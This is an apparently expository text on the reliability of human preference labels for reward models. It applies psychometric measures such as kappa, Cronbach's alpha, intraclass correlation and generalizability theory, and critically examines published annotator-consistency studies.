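Test–retest reliability is the correlation between two rounds of the same measurement. To estimate it for labels, researchers would have the same annotators rate the same responses again after a delay. This method counts carelessness and passing moods as error, but not an annotator's lasting tastes. If the delay is too short, annotators may remember their answers, which inflates the correlation. If it is too long, the true scores may have changed. For example, a response that names a country's president can become wrong between rounds, and annotators can change their minds about what makes a good response. Furr and Bacharach note that researchers often leave two to eight weeks between tests of stable traits. They also warn that researchers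 cannot tell from a low correlation whether the measurement was poor or the true scores changed.

Alternate-forms reliability is the correlation between two versions of a measure. The second version can be a different annotator, which makes differences in personal taste count as error, or a reworded question, which makes the effects of wording count as error. The two versions may measure different things, however, as when one question asks which response is more helpful and the other asks which is more pleasant.

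Errors can also carry over from one version to the other and inflate the estimate of reliability. Furr and Bacharach construct an example in which each version has a true reliability of only 0.38, but the errors on the two versions correlate at 0.93, perhaps because people were in the same mood for both. The two sets of scores then correlate at 0.96. The same could happen when an annotator answers two versions of a question in one sitting.

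Internal consistency can be estimated from one sitting, but only if the measure has several parts, which a single overall preference does not. If an annotator rates accuracy, clarity and completeness separately, the correlations between those ratings show how consistent they are. The oldest method splits the parts into halves, correlates the halves and applies the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the whole measure. The estimate can depend heavily on the split. For one four-item test, Furr and Bacharach get 0.43 from one split and 0.94 from another.

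| Estimate | Procedure for labels | Counted as error | Can pass for true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest | The same annotators label the same responses weeks later | Carelessness, moods, real changes of mind | Lasting personal tastes, remembered answers |
| Alternate forms: another annotator | A second annotator labels the same responses | Carelessness, moods, personal tastes | Tastes that annotators share |
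| Alternate forms: another wording | The same annotators answer a reworded question | Effects of wording | Personal tastes, and moods if both versions share a sitting |
| Internal consistency | Each annotator rates several qualities in one sitting | Differences between the questions | Moods, and a general impression that affects every rating |

The estimates can differ widely for the same labels. Suppose that 2 of the 6 units of error variance in the example come from annotators' lasting personal tastes for particular responses. Two annotators don't share these tastes, so their ratings correlate at 4/10 = 0.40. A single annotator's tastes persist between rounds, so their two sets of ratings correlate at 6/10 = 0.60. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wants to know how annotators in general would rate a response needs the 0.40, while one who is training a personal assistant for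 that annotator may prefer the 0.60. Later methods can estimate several sources of error at once.

### Coefficient alpha and omega

Coefficient alpha, also known as Cronbach's alpha, avoids the choice between splits by using all the parts. For $k$ parts with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and a total score with variance $\sigma_S^2$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right)$$

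Alpha is higher when the parts vary together more strongly, because this makes the variance of their total larger. The parts can be annotators. Three annotators from the running example each have a variance of 10, and each pair has a covariance of 4, so their total has a variance of 30 + 24 = 54. Alpha is then 1.5 × (1 − 30/54) = 0.67, which matches the Spearman–Brown result. For yes-or-no answers, this formula is called KR-20.

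Alpha equals the reliability only if the parts' errors are independent and each part reflects the true score equally strongly, though parts may differ by a constant. The second condition allows one annotator to be harsher than another, as long as the harsher one takes the same number of points off every response. It is violated when some annotators' ratings change more with quality than others' do.

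Omega allows for such differences. It starts from a model in which part $i$ responds to the common trait with strength $\lambda_i$ (its loading) and has its own error variance $\sigma_{E_i}^2$. With the trait's variance set to 1,

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \sigma_{E_i}^2}$$

If three annotators have loadings of 3, 2 and 1 and each has an error variance of 6, omega is 36/(36 + 18) = 0.67. Their ratings have variances of 15, 10 and 7, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 32/54) = 0.61, which underestimates the reliability. If all three loadings were 2, both coefficients would be 0.67. The Stanford chapter accordingly treats alpha as a special case of omega.

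Alpha can underestimate reliability, but its more serious fault is that it overestimates reliability when the parts share errors. Suppose one annotator rates three qualities of each response, and the true scores for the three qualities rise and fall together. Each rating has a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 6, and half of the error variance comes from a passing general impression that shifts all three ratings equally. Alpha is then 0.88, but the true reliability of the total is only 0.50, because alpha counts the shared impression as true score. Omega is also 0.88, because its common factor includes the impression. Alpha is less prone to this problem when it is calculated across annotators than across one annotator's answers, because separate annotators are unlikely to have the same passing impression.

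A high alpha also does not show that the parts measure one thing. Six ratings that all correlate with each other at 0.30 have a standardised alpha of 0.72. Three ratings of accuracy and three of friendliness, taken together, have the same alpha if they correlate at 0.60 within each group and 0.10 between the groups. Adding up the six ratings would make sense in the first case, but in the second it would mix two nearly unrelated qualities. Alpha also does not show that the ratings measure the intended quality. The Stanford chapter warns that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be a reliable measure of how much of the test had leaked into models' training data.

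Furr and Bacharach think most people who report alpha give little thought to these assumptions, and use it because it needs only one sitting and statistical software prints it by default. They still consider it a reasonable choice most of the time. Lee Cronbach, who named alpha in 1951, was less content with it by 2004 and encouraged researchers to use generalizability theory instead.

### Similar responses give less reliable labels

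Reliability depends on how much the things being measured differ, as well as on how carefully people measure them. If students of nearly equal ability take an algebra test, the differences between their scores are mostly error, so reliability is low even if the test is excellent. Psychometricians therefore describe reliability as a property of a set of scores, not of a test. Furr and Bacharach cite a review of more than 150 studies of the MMPI, a widely used questionnaire for psychological disorders. Many of the questionnaire's clinical scales were more reliable among patients than among other people, perhaps partly because patients differ more in what the scales measure.

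The same annotators, with the same error variance of 6, can therefore look good or bad depending on the responses:

| True variance of the responses | Reliability of one rating | Standard error | Annotators needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.45 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.45 | 24 |

The annotators are equally precise in every row. If a developer starts by comparing weak and strong models and later compares several responses from one good model, reliability may fall sharply even though the annotators are as careful as before. A developer can also inflate reliability by adding some terrible responses to the set, without improving the labels on the difficult pairs.

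The same holds for forced choices. If 90% of annotators prefer the same response in each pair, and that response is equally often on the left and on the right, the proportion who choose the left response is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.1 for the rest. This gives a true variance of 0.16. The total variance of a single choice is 0.25, so its reliability is 0.64. If the majorities are only 60%, the true variance is 0.01 and the reliability is 0.04. Combining the choices of 24 annotators would then raise the reliability to only 0.50.

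These figures come from the formulas and do not describe any actual preference dataset. They show why a reliability figure is hard to interpret without a description of the responses that were compared. They also complicate the advice to compare responses that are close in reward. Such comparisons give more information about the size of the reward gap if the Bradley–Terry model is right, but each label is less reliable as evidence of which response is better.

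### The reliability of a difference

Reward models learn from differences between two responses to the same prompt. A developer who collects separate ratings can subtract one from the other, but the difference is usually less reliable than either rating. For ratings $X$ and $Y$ with reliabilities $R_X$ and $R_Y$, correlation $r$ and independent errors, the reliability of $X - Y$ is

$$R_D = \frac{\sigma_X^2R_X + \sigma_Y^2R_Y - 2r\sigma_X\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2r\sigma_X\sigma_Y}$$

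If the two ratings have the same variance and the same reliability $R$, this becomes

$$R_D = \frac{R-r}{1-r}$$

The correlation $r$ is taken across prompts and is usually positive, because some prompts are easy and get two good responses while others are hard and get two poor ones. Subtracting one rating from the other removes what the two responses have in common but keeps the errors in both ratings. Chen and Krauss note that the reliability of the difference approaches zero as $r$ approaches the reliability of the ratings.

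In the running example, suppose that 3 of the 4 units of true variance come from differences between prompts and only 1 from differences between responses to the same prompt. The two ratings then correlate at 3/10 = 0.30, and their difference has a reliability of (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.14. The table above gives the same figure for a true variance of 1, because only that 1 unit distinguishes responses to the same prompt. The reliability of 0.40 describes ratings pooled across prompts, and most of the true variance in those ratings does not help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt. Averaging six annotators raises the reliability of the ratings to 0.80, but that of the differences only to 0.50.

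Difference scores have a poor reputation, which Furr and Bacharach say may be "a bit undeserved". The reliability formula gives low values when true differences vary little and higher ones when they vary a lot. Comparisons can be right even when the value is low. If model A's response is truly 4 points better than model B's for every prompt, the true difference never varies, so the reliability of A's rating minus B's is zero. With normally distributed errors and a standard error of 2.45 per rating, A's response would still get the higher rating about 88% of the time. The reliability of the difference shows how well the ratings distinguish prompts where A's lead is large from prompts where it is small.

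We can also expect direct comparisons to be more reliable than subtracting one rating from another. The formula for subtraction assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent, which is plausible if different annotators rate the two responses on different days. When one annotator judges both together, a bad mood or a misreading of the prompt may affect both judgements in the same way and cancel out. In the example, the difference has a true variance of 2 and, if errors are independent, an error variance of 12. If the errors correlate at 0.50, the error variance falls to 6 and reliability rises from 0.14 to 0.25. If they correlate at 0.75, reliability rises to 0.40. The standard formula would not show this improvement, because shared errors also raise $r$. At an error correlation of 0.50, $r$ would be 0.60 and the formula would give an impossible reliability of −0.50.

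Side-by-side judgement can also add errors. The Stanford chapter describes AI judges that favour whichever response comes first, and recommends randomising the order so that this preference becomes noise that averages out. The same precaution makes sense for human annotators. Comparing responses directly is more reliable than subtracting separate ratings only if it cancels more error than it adds. A developer could test this by having some annotators rate the responses separately and others compare them, then repeating both procedures to see which gives more consistent choices.

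## How far annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Developers who describe the quality of their preference labels usually report how often two annotators gave the same label. That figure is easy to misread because annotators who guess will also agree some of the time, and how often they do depends on the task.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Two people who toss coins to choose between response A and response B agree about half the time, so 60% agreement on that task is little better than guessing. On a task with ten equally common labels, guessing would produce about 10% agreement, so 60% would be far better than chance.

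Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose that two annotators mark 100 responses as harmful or harmless, and then do the same for a second set that contains few harmful responses:

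| Set | Both mark harmful | Both mark harmless | Only annotator 1 marks harmful | Only annotator 2 marks harmful | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Mostly harmless | 1 | 89 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.11 |

In the half-harmful set, each annotator marks 50 responses as harmful, so $p_e$ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50. In the mostly harmless set, each marks only six, so $p_e$ is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, which leaves little room to improve on chance. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, because annotator 2 agrees with only one of annotator 1's six harmful labels, and the 90% agreement comes almost entirely from responses that both mark as harmless. But the annotators weren't necessarily careless, because kappa, like reliability, falls when the responses in a set are similar.

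*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants apply remembered preferences only when they should, reports an extreme case of high agreement with a low kappa. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and agreed on 97.75% of their judgements, but kappa was −0.010. This would happen if, for example, one annotator rejected three items out of 400, the other rejected six, and they never rejected the same one. Both annotators found few faults, but the check provides no evidence that they would recognise the same ones.

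Choices between two responses mostly avoid this problem if the developer randomises which response comes first. Each annotator then picks the first response about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

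$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The formula works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it lets researchers count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For the mostly harmless set above, it gives 0.12, almost the same as kappa. This alpha is unrelated to Cronbach's coefficient alpha. Two variants of kappa share some of these features. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators, and weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

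The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

$\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between responses, $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance in annotators' severity, and $\sigma_E^2$ is all remaining variance. With variances of 4, 2 and 4, the result is 4/10 = 0.40. A common alternative leaves out $\sigma_A^2$ and gives 4/8 = 0.50. It ignores severity because a harsh annotator can still put responses in the right order. This is enough if the same annotators rate all the responses and only the ranking matters. A developer who discards every response rated below 3 needs the version that includes severity.

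### Agreement and reliability

Agreement measures whether labels match, while reliability measures how well they distinguish one response from another. If one annotator gives four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, their ratings never match but correlate perfectly. The *PairPref* check shows the reverse, with near-total agreement but no sign that the labels distinguish good items from bad.

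For two-way choices, kappa equals the reliability of a single choice if annotators are interchangeable and positions are balanced. When 90% of annotators favour the same response in every pair, two of them agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so kappa is 0.64, the same as the reliability calculated earlier for that case. Under the same conditions, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of combined labels. Agreement of 73% implies a reliability of 0.46 for one label and 0.72 for the combined labels of three annotators, while agreement of 63% implies 0.26 and 0.51.

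### What preference datasets report

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. It had screened these annotators, partly for agreement with its own researchers. In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 Stanford project that simulated human feedback with language models, found that each human annotator agreed with the majority of the others about 66% of the time on average. Two individuals would probably have agreed less often, because a majority is less noisy than an individual.

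More recent datasets cover harder material. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16. Annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (2026) compare answers to legal questions using a written rubric. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of responses and could declare a tie. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), students relabeled part of Anthropic's 2022 data and could also choose no preference.

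| Material | Options | Raw agreement | Published coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, 2026 | A or B | 71.4% | Fleiss's kappa 0.43 |
| Legal answers, 2026 | A or B | about 80% | none |
| General questions, 2026 | A, B or tie | none | Krippendorff's alpha 0.47 |
| Anthropic data, relabelled 2025 | A, B or no preference | 59% | Weighted kappa 0.40 |

Most of the gap between the 59% and the 71.4% comes from the extra "no preference" option. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose A, B and no preference in 43%, 37% and 20% of cases, so chance agreement was only 36%. The chance-corrected coefficients, 0.40 and 0.43, are nearly equal. The legal figure is higher but imprecise, because it comes from a check of about 67 pairs (5% of 1,331), which leaves a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.

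In 63% of disagreements over the general questions, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Treating every mismatch alike would therefore overstate how often people hold opposite views. The 0.47 figure also excludes one of the six annotators, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). Dropping the least typical person tends to raise agreement whether or not that person was wrong.

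Agreement also varies by subject. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 in law and regulation and 0.48 in science and technology, but 0.37 in daily life and 0.35 in the arts. One would expect this pattern if part of the disagreement is about taste, but experts might also take less care over questions with no checkable answer.

### Ratings against choices

Developers often prefer choices to ratings because they expect choices to be more consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 items, half from Anthropic's helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. The labellers were 33 graduate students who had an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant. Two students labelled each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order. They rated each response from 1 to 5, and separately chose the better one and said how much better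 it was, or chose neither.

Agreement was about the same for ratings and direct choices. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices that included strength of preference. When the researchers turned each pair of ratings into a preference, students agreed on 54% of items (kappa 0.38), compared with 59% (kappa 0.40) for direct choices. Side-by-side judgement therefore showed little of the advantage that the theory of difference scores makes plausible.

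The students' choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time (kappa 0.50), about as often as they matched another student's choices. Much of the mismatch involved "no preference" labels, and counting those as compatible with a preference for either side raises agreement to 88%.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that when students disagreed about an item in one format, they usually agreed about it in the other. The correlation between the two sets of disagreements was 0.2. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item, but their data are too limited to show this. Two labels give a very noisy estimate of how contentious an item is, and two noisy estimates will correlate weakly even if some items really are harder. They also found that kappa rises to 0.70 or more without the most disputed items, but this is weak evidence of quality because removing disagreements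 automatically raises agreement.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports the opposite result for experts' aesthetic judgements. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when it came from choices, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when it came from ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 and anywhere from 10% to 81% of their scores at either 1 or 5. Someone who gives almost only 1s and 5s cannot show how the good items rank against each other, or how the bad ones do. Choices may therefore help most when annotators have no common understanding of the scale, though the two studies also measured agreement differently, one by comparing individual labels and the other by comparing whole rankings.

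### Answers without a settled opinion

Two annotators can disagree because they have different preferences or because each one's answers change from day to day. Political scientists and psychologists have long studied the second cause.

The term *non-attitude* comes from Converse's study of unstable political opinions. It means an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues summarize later research as showing that such answers do not predict people's behavior or fit with their related views, and that the distribution of answers shifts sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes on questions they have never considered.

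According to Slovic's 1995 idea of *constructed preference*, people often have no ready-made ranking of the options and build one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people's choices contradicted their ratings in the 1971 experiments, and why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different decisions. An annotator who sees a chatbot decline to take sides on a political question might think of its balance one day and its unhelpfulness the next. Both concerns are real, so the average of many such answers gives some information about how much weight each one has, which an average of non-attitudes does not.

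### Self-contradiction in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both phenomena in two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the responses on an unnumbered slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. An opening message got up to four responses from different models. Later messages got two, both from the model the participant had rated highest. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts.

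Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage measures self-contradiction precisely. In PRISM, almost all the inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have noticed a real difference between the responses. The 19.9% is also hard to reconcile with the average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest must differ by an average of at least about 59 points, but the identical repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differ by 35.

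In a robustness check in the same work, with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. This result fits the average better but may have a different flaw. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 head-to-head comparisons between models in PRISM, so the larger pool may consist mostly of pairs of different responses to the same prompt, which people ought to score differently. The claim that the typical PRISM annotator contradicts themselves on more than half of similar pairs (56.4%) appears to rest on this larger pool.

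In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, and the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs, so a gap of 15 points between an annotator's two ratings could be correct. They allowed for this in a closer analysis and found 78 strongly inconsistent observations (11.6%). In 31 of them, the annotator rated the milder prompt as clearly more harmful. In the other 47, the annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points although the two prompts were the same request in different words. This happened in 16.7% of the observations from such pairs.

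The rate varied with the subject, from 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. The group's average also fell from 80 to 65, so part of this effect is a shared reaction to the wording. People may also not have considered the two requests equivalent.

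### The 44 identical repeats

The most striking evidence is a set of 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave the same response from the same model different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories and proposed a treatment for each:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
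| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the interface or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a statement about leaders of insurrections | 63, 85 | Train on it |

The 57% comes from cases selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded people who gave a response the same score twice. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are non-attitudes.

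Kirk and colleagues had already made a check without that selection, using a different set of 44 cases in which the same person rated identical responses to the same prompt. The scores differed by an average of 5.8 points and a median of 1. When different people rated the same response to the same prompt, the average gap was 35.4 points. This suggests that the slider itself adds little noise. The check doesn't show whether ratings are stable over time, because nearly all the duplicates appeared on screen together and annotators could see that they matched.

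Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' cases may also be identical responses shown together on one screen, although they describe them as ratings on different occasions. After the opening message, both responses came from the same model, which could produce the same text twice. Several of the examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to someone giving thanks for investment advice, and a person is unlikely to have typed the same message on two occasions and got an identical reply. Four of the nine examples they print also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider starts in the middle, some of those annotators may never have moved it. The labels would still be noise for a reward model, but the remedy would be a better interface, and the cases would be little evidence about whether people have preferences.

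The researchers assigned the categories themselves by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They cite this pattern as support for the scheme, but it follows largely from how they assigned the categories. A person who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 might instead be bored, or might be rating it against whatever else is on the screen.

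### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

In a simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the majority verdict on harm for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%). The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The paper reports that filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses 18.6% of verdicts, but only the sum of the two counts, 28, comes close to that figure. Splitting the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, and readers need that number to judge the effect of filtering.

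The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. An obvious objection is that people who rate everything near 100 are consistent by construction. It applies to the 15-point test, which nobody can fail by using only scores from 90 to 100. But this analysis uses a different measure, the inconsistency ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within one harm theme}}{\text{expected variance of that person's ratings in a random set of the same size}}$$

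For someone who rates everything near 100, both variances are small and the ratio is about 1, which counts as unstructured.

A related objection does apply, because the ratio mixes instability with careful distinctions between prompts. Suppose one annotator gives 100 to every prompt about child safety and 10 to every prompt about school records. The ratio is 0 for both themes. A second annotator who distinguishes mild from serious prompts within each theme gets a much higher ratio, even if both would repeat every rating exactly a week later. Li and colleagues generated their prompts at graded levels of harm, so prompts within a theme do differ. Annotators who give the maximum to whole categories may therefore look consistent because they are strict. The 13-point gap is real, but it doesn't establish that unstable annotators are more lenient.

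### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. Their argument is persuasive for the reactor prompts but less so for greetings, where a generally careful person might well stop trying. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict the inconsistency ratio, so a developer could not solve the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

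Another objection is that statisticians can already model noisy annotators, for instance by adding parameters for each person and each item to the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these models but argue that a single noise term cannot distinguish between a missing opinion, an effect of wording and a real but unsettled view, which require different responses from the developer. This argument is sound, but their categories depend on a researcher's reading of each case, which would be hard to repeat for a large dataset.

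They argue that some of the noise is directional and so would not average out, an argument that relies on the disputed 13-point gap. They calculate that repeating 5% of the labels in a 10,000-label project, at 50 cents a label, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or whether filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

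### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of whether participants agreed with their own earlier judgments. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

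| First answer | Same response preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The chance level here is below 50%, because answering "about the same" the second time counts as a change. About 18% of the judgements in the main study were ties, and someone who guessed at random, choosing a tie that often, would repeat the first choice about 41% of the time. Slight preferences therefore probably contain some information. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and that calculation treats the 75 judgements as independent although they come from ten people. The gap is in the expected direction, but a larger retest could easily shrink it.

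If each judgement is made afresh, two annotators cannot on average agree with each other more often than annotators agree with themselves on the same pairs. So if self-agreement in ordinary preference data were about 68%, as it was overall in this retest, many published agreement rates could be explained without lasting differences in taste. The retest cannot settle whether such differences contribute to disagreement, because each participant judged only their own questions and no two people judged the same pairs.

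In response to the result, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. The developers who reduced the eight-point scale to a binary choice weighted slight and strong preferences equally.

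## Separating the effects of annotators, prompts and occasions

A developer can't tell from an agreement rate what to fix. Suppose two annotators give the same response a 3 and a 6 out of 10. If the first annotator is harsher about everything, the developer can estimate the difference and add it back. If the first annotator dislikes numbered lists and this response is one, a constant correction won't help, but ratings from more people will. If the first annotator was tired, they might give the same response a 6 on another day. Prompt difficulty also affects comparisons of ratings across prompts, because almost any model can answer an easy question well. Classical test theory combines all of these effects in a single error term, so a developer can use it to estimate the amount of error but not to decide how to reduce it.

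### Variance components and the G study

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out at length in 1972, splits that error term into parts. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module for people who design tests, starts from facets, which are sets of measurement conditions that an investigator would accept as interchangeable. One facet might be all the annotators a developer could have hired, and another all the prompts it could have used. The investigator decides how wide each facet is. A developer that would accept any fluent English speaker as an annotator has a wider facet than one that would accept only lawyers, and the two may get different results from the same method.

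With annotators as the only facet, the variance of single ratings has three components:

$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{RA,E}^2$$

As in the intraclass correlation, $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between responses and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance in annotators' severity. The term $\sigma_{RA,E}^2$ combines the interaction (how particular annotators react to particular responses) with all remaining error.

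A G study (generalizability study) estimates these components. In the simplest design, every annotator rates every response:

| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Annotator 2 is 2 points harsher on three of the responses and 6 points harsher on response A. The extra 4 points could come from a real dislike of response A or from a mistake.

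The calculation uses mean squares from analysis of variance. The mean square for responses is the sum of the squared distances between the response averages and the overall average, multiplied by the number of annotators and divided by one less than the number of responses: 2 × (0 + 9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 12. The same calculation for annotators gives 4 × (2.25 + 2.25)/1 = 18. What remains after removing both sets of averages has a mean square of 2. Leftover error also spreads the averages apart, so the estimates subtract it:

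$$\hat\sigma_R^2 = \frac{12-2}{2} = 5, \qquad \hat\sigma_A^2 = \frac{18-2}{4} = 4, \qquad \hat\sigma_{RA,E}^2 = 2$$

Severity is therefore twice as large as all the other error in these ratings. A real G study would need far more than eight ratings, because estimates from so few are very imprecise.

### Planning data collection with a D study

A D study (decision study) uses the components to predict how dependable scores would be under a different plan. The prediction depends on whether the decision is relative or absolute. A relative decision uses only the order of the responses, as when a developer keeps the best of four. An absolute decision uses the level of the score, as when a developer applies a cutoff. If the same annotators rate every response, their severity counts as error only for absolute decisions, and the two versions of the intraclass correlation differ in the same way. *How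 many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI raters.

For the average of $n$ annotators, the two coefficients are

$$G = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_{RA,E}^2/n}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{RA,E}^2)/n}$$

Suppose that a G study finds components of 0.30 for responses, 0.15 for severity, and 0.55 for interaction and residual error. One annotator then gives a relative coefficient of 0.30/0.85 = 0.35 and an absolute one of 0.30/1.00 = 0.30. With five annotators, the severity component falls to 0.03 and the last one to 0.11:

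| Annotators per response | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

A developer who wants 0.80 needs eight annotators to rank the responses but ten to apply a cutoff.

The coefficients in the relative column also hold only if the same people rate every response. Many annotation projects send each response to whoever is available. One response may then get five harsh annotators while another gets five lenient ones, so differences in severity can change the responses' ranking as well as their absolute scores. If each response has its own five annotators, the coefficient for ranking falls from 0.73 to 0.68. The developer could recover most of the loss without buying more ratings, by assigning the same people to all responses to a prompt or by estimating each annotator's severity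 and correcting for it.

Having the same annotator repeat ratings on other days reduces only the part of the error that changes from day to day. Suppose that 0.20 of the 0.55 comes from annotators' lasting tastes for particular responses, and the other 0.35 changes from day to day. If one annotator rates each response once on each of five days, the relative coefficient is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20 + 0.07) = 0.53. If five annotators each rate every response once, the coefficient is 0.73 with the same number of ratings. Unlimited repeats from one annotator could not raise it above 0.60, because they do not average out that person's tastes.

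### Adding prompts

Brennan's main example has two facets. Students write essays on several prompts, and raters score every essay. If language models take the place of the students, this becomes a common way for people to evaluate AI. The invented components are:

| Component | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | Some students write better |
| Prompts | 0.06 | Some prompts are harder |
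| Raters | 0.02 | Some raters are harsher |
| Student × prompt | 0.15 | Students are better at some prompts than others |
| Student × rater | 0.04 | Raters rank students differently |
| Prompt × rater | 0.00 | Raters are harsher on some prompts |
| Everything else | 0.12 | Three-way interaction and residual error |

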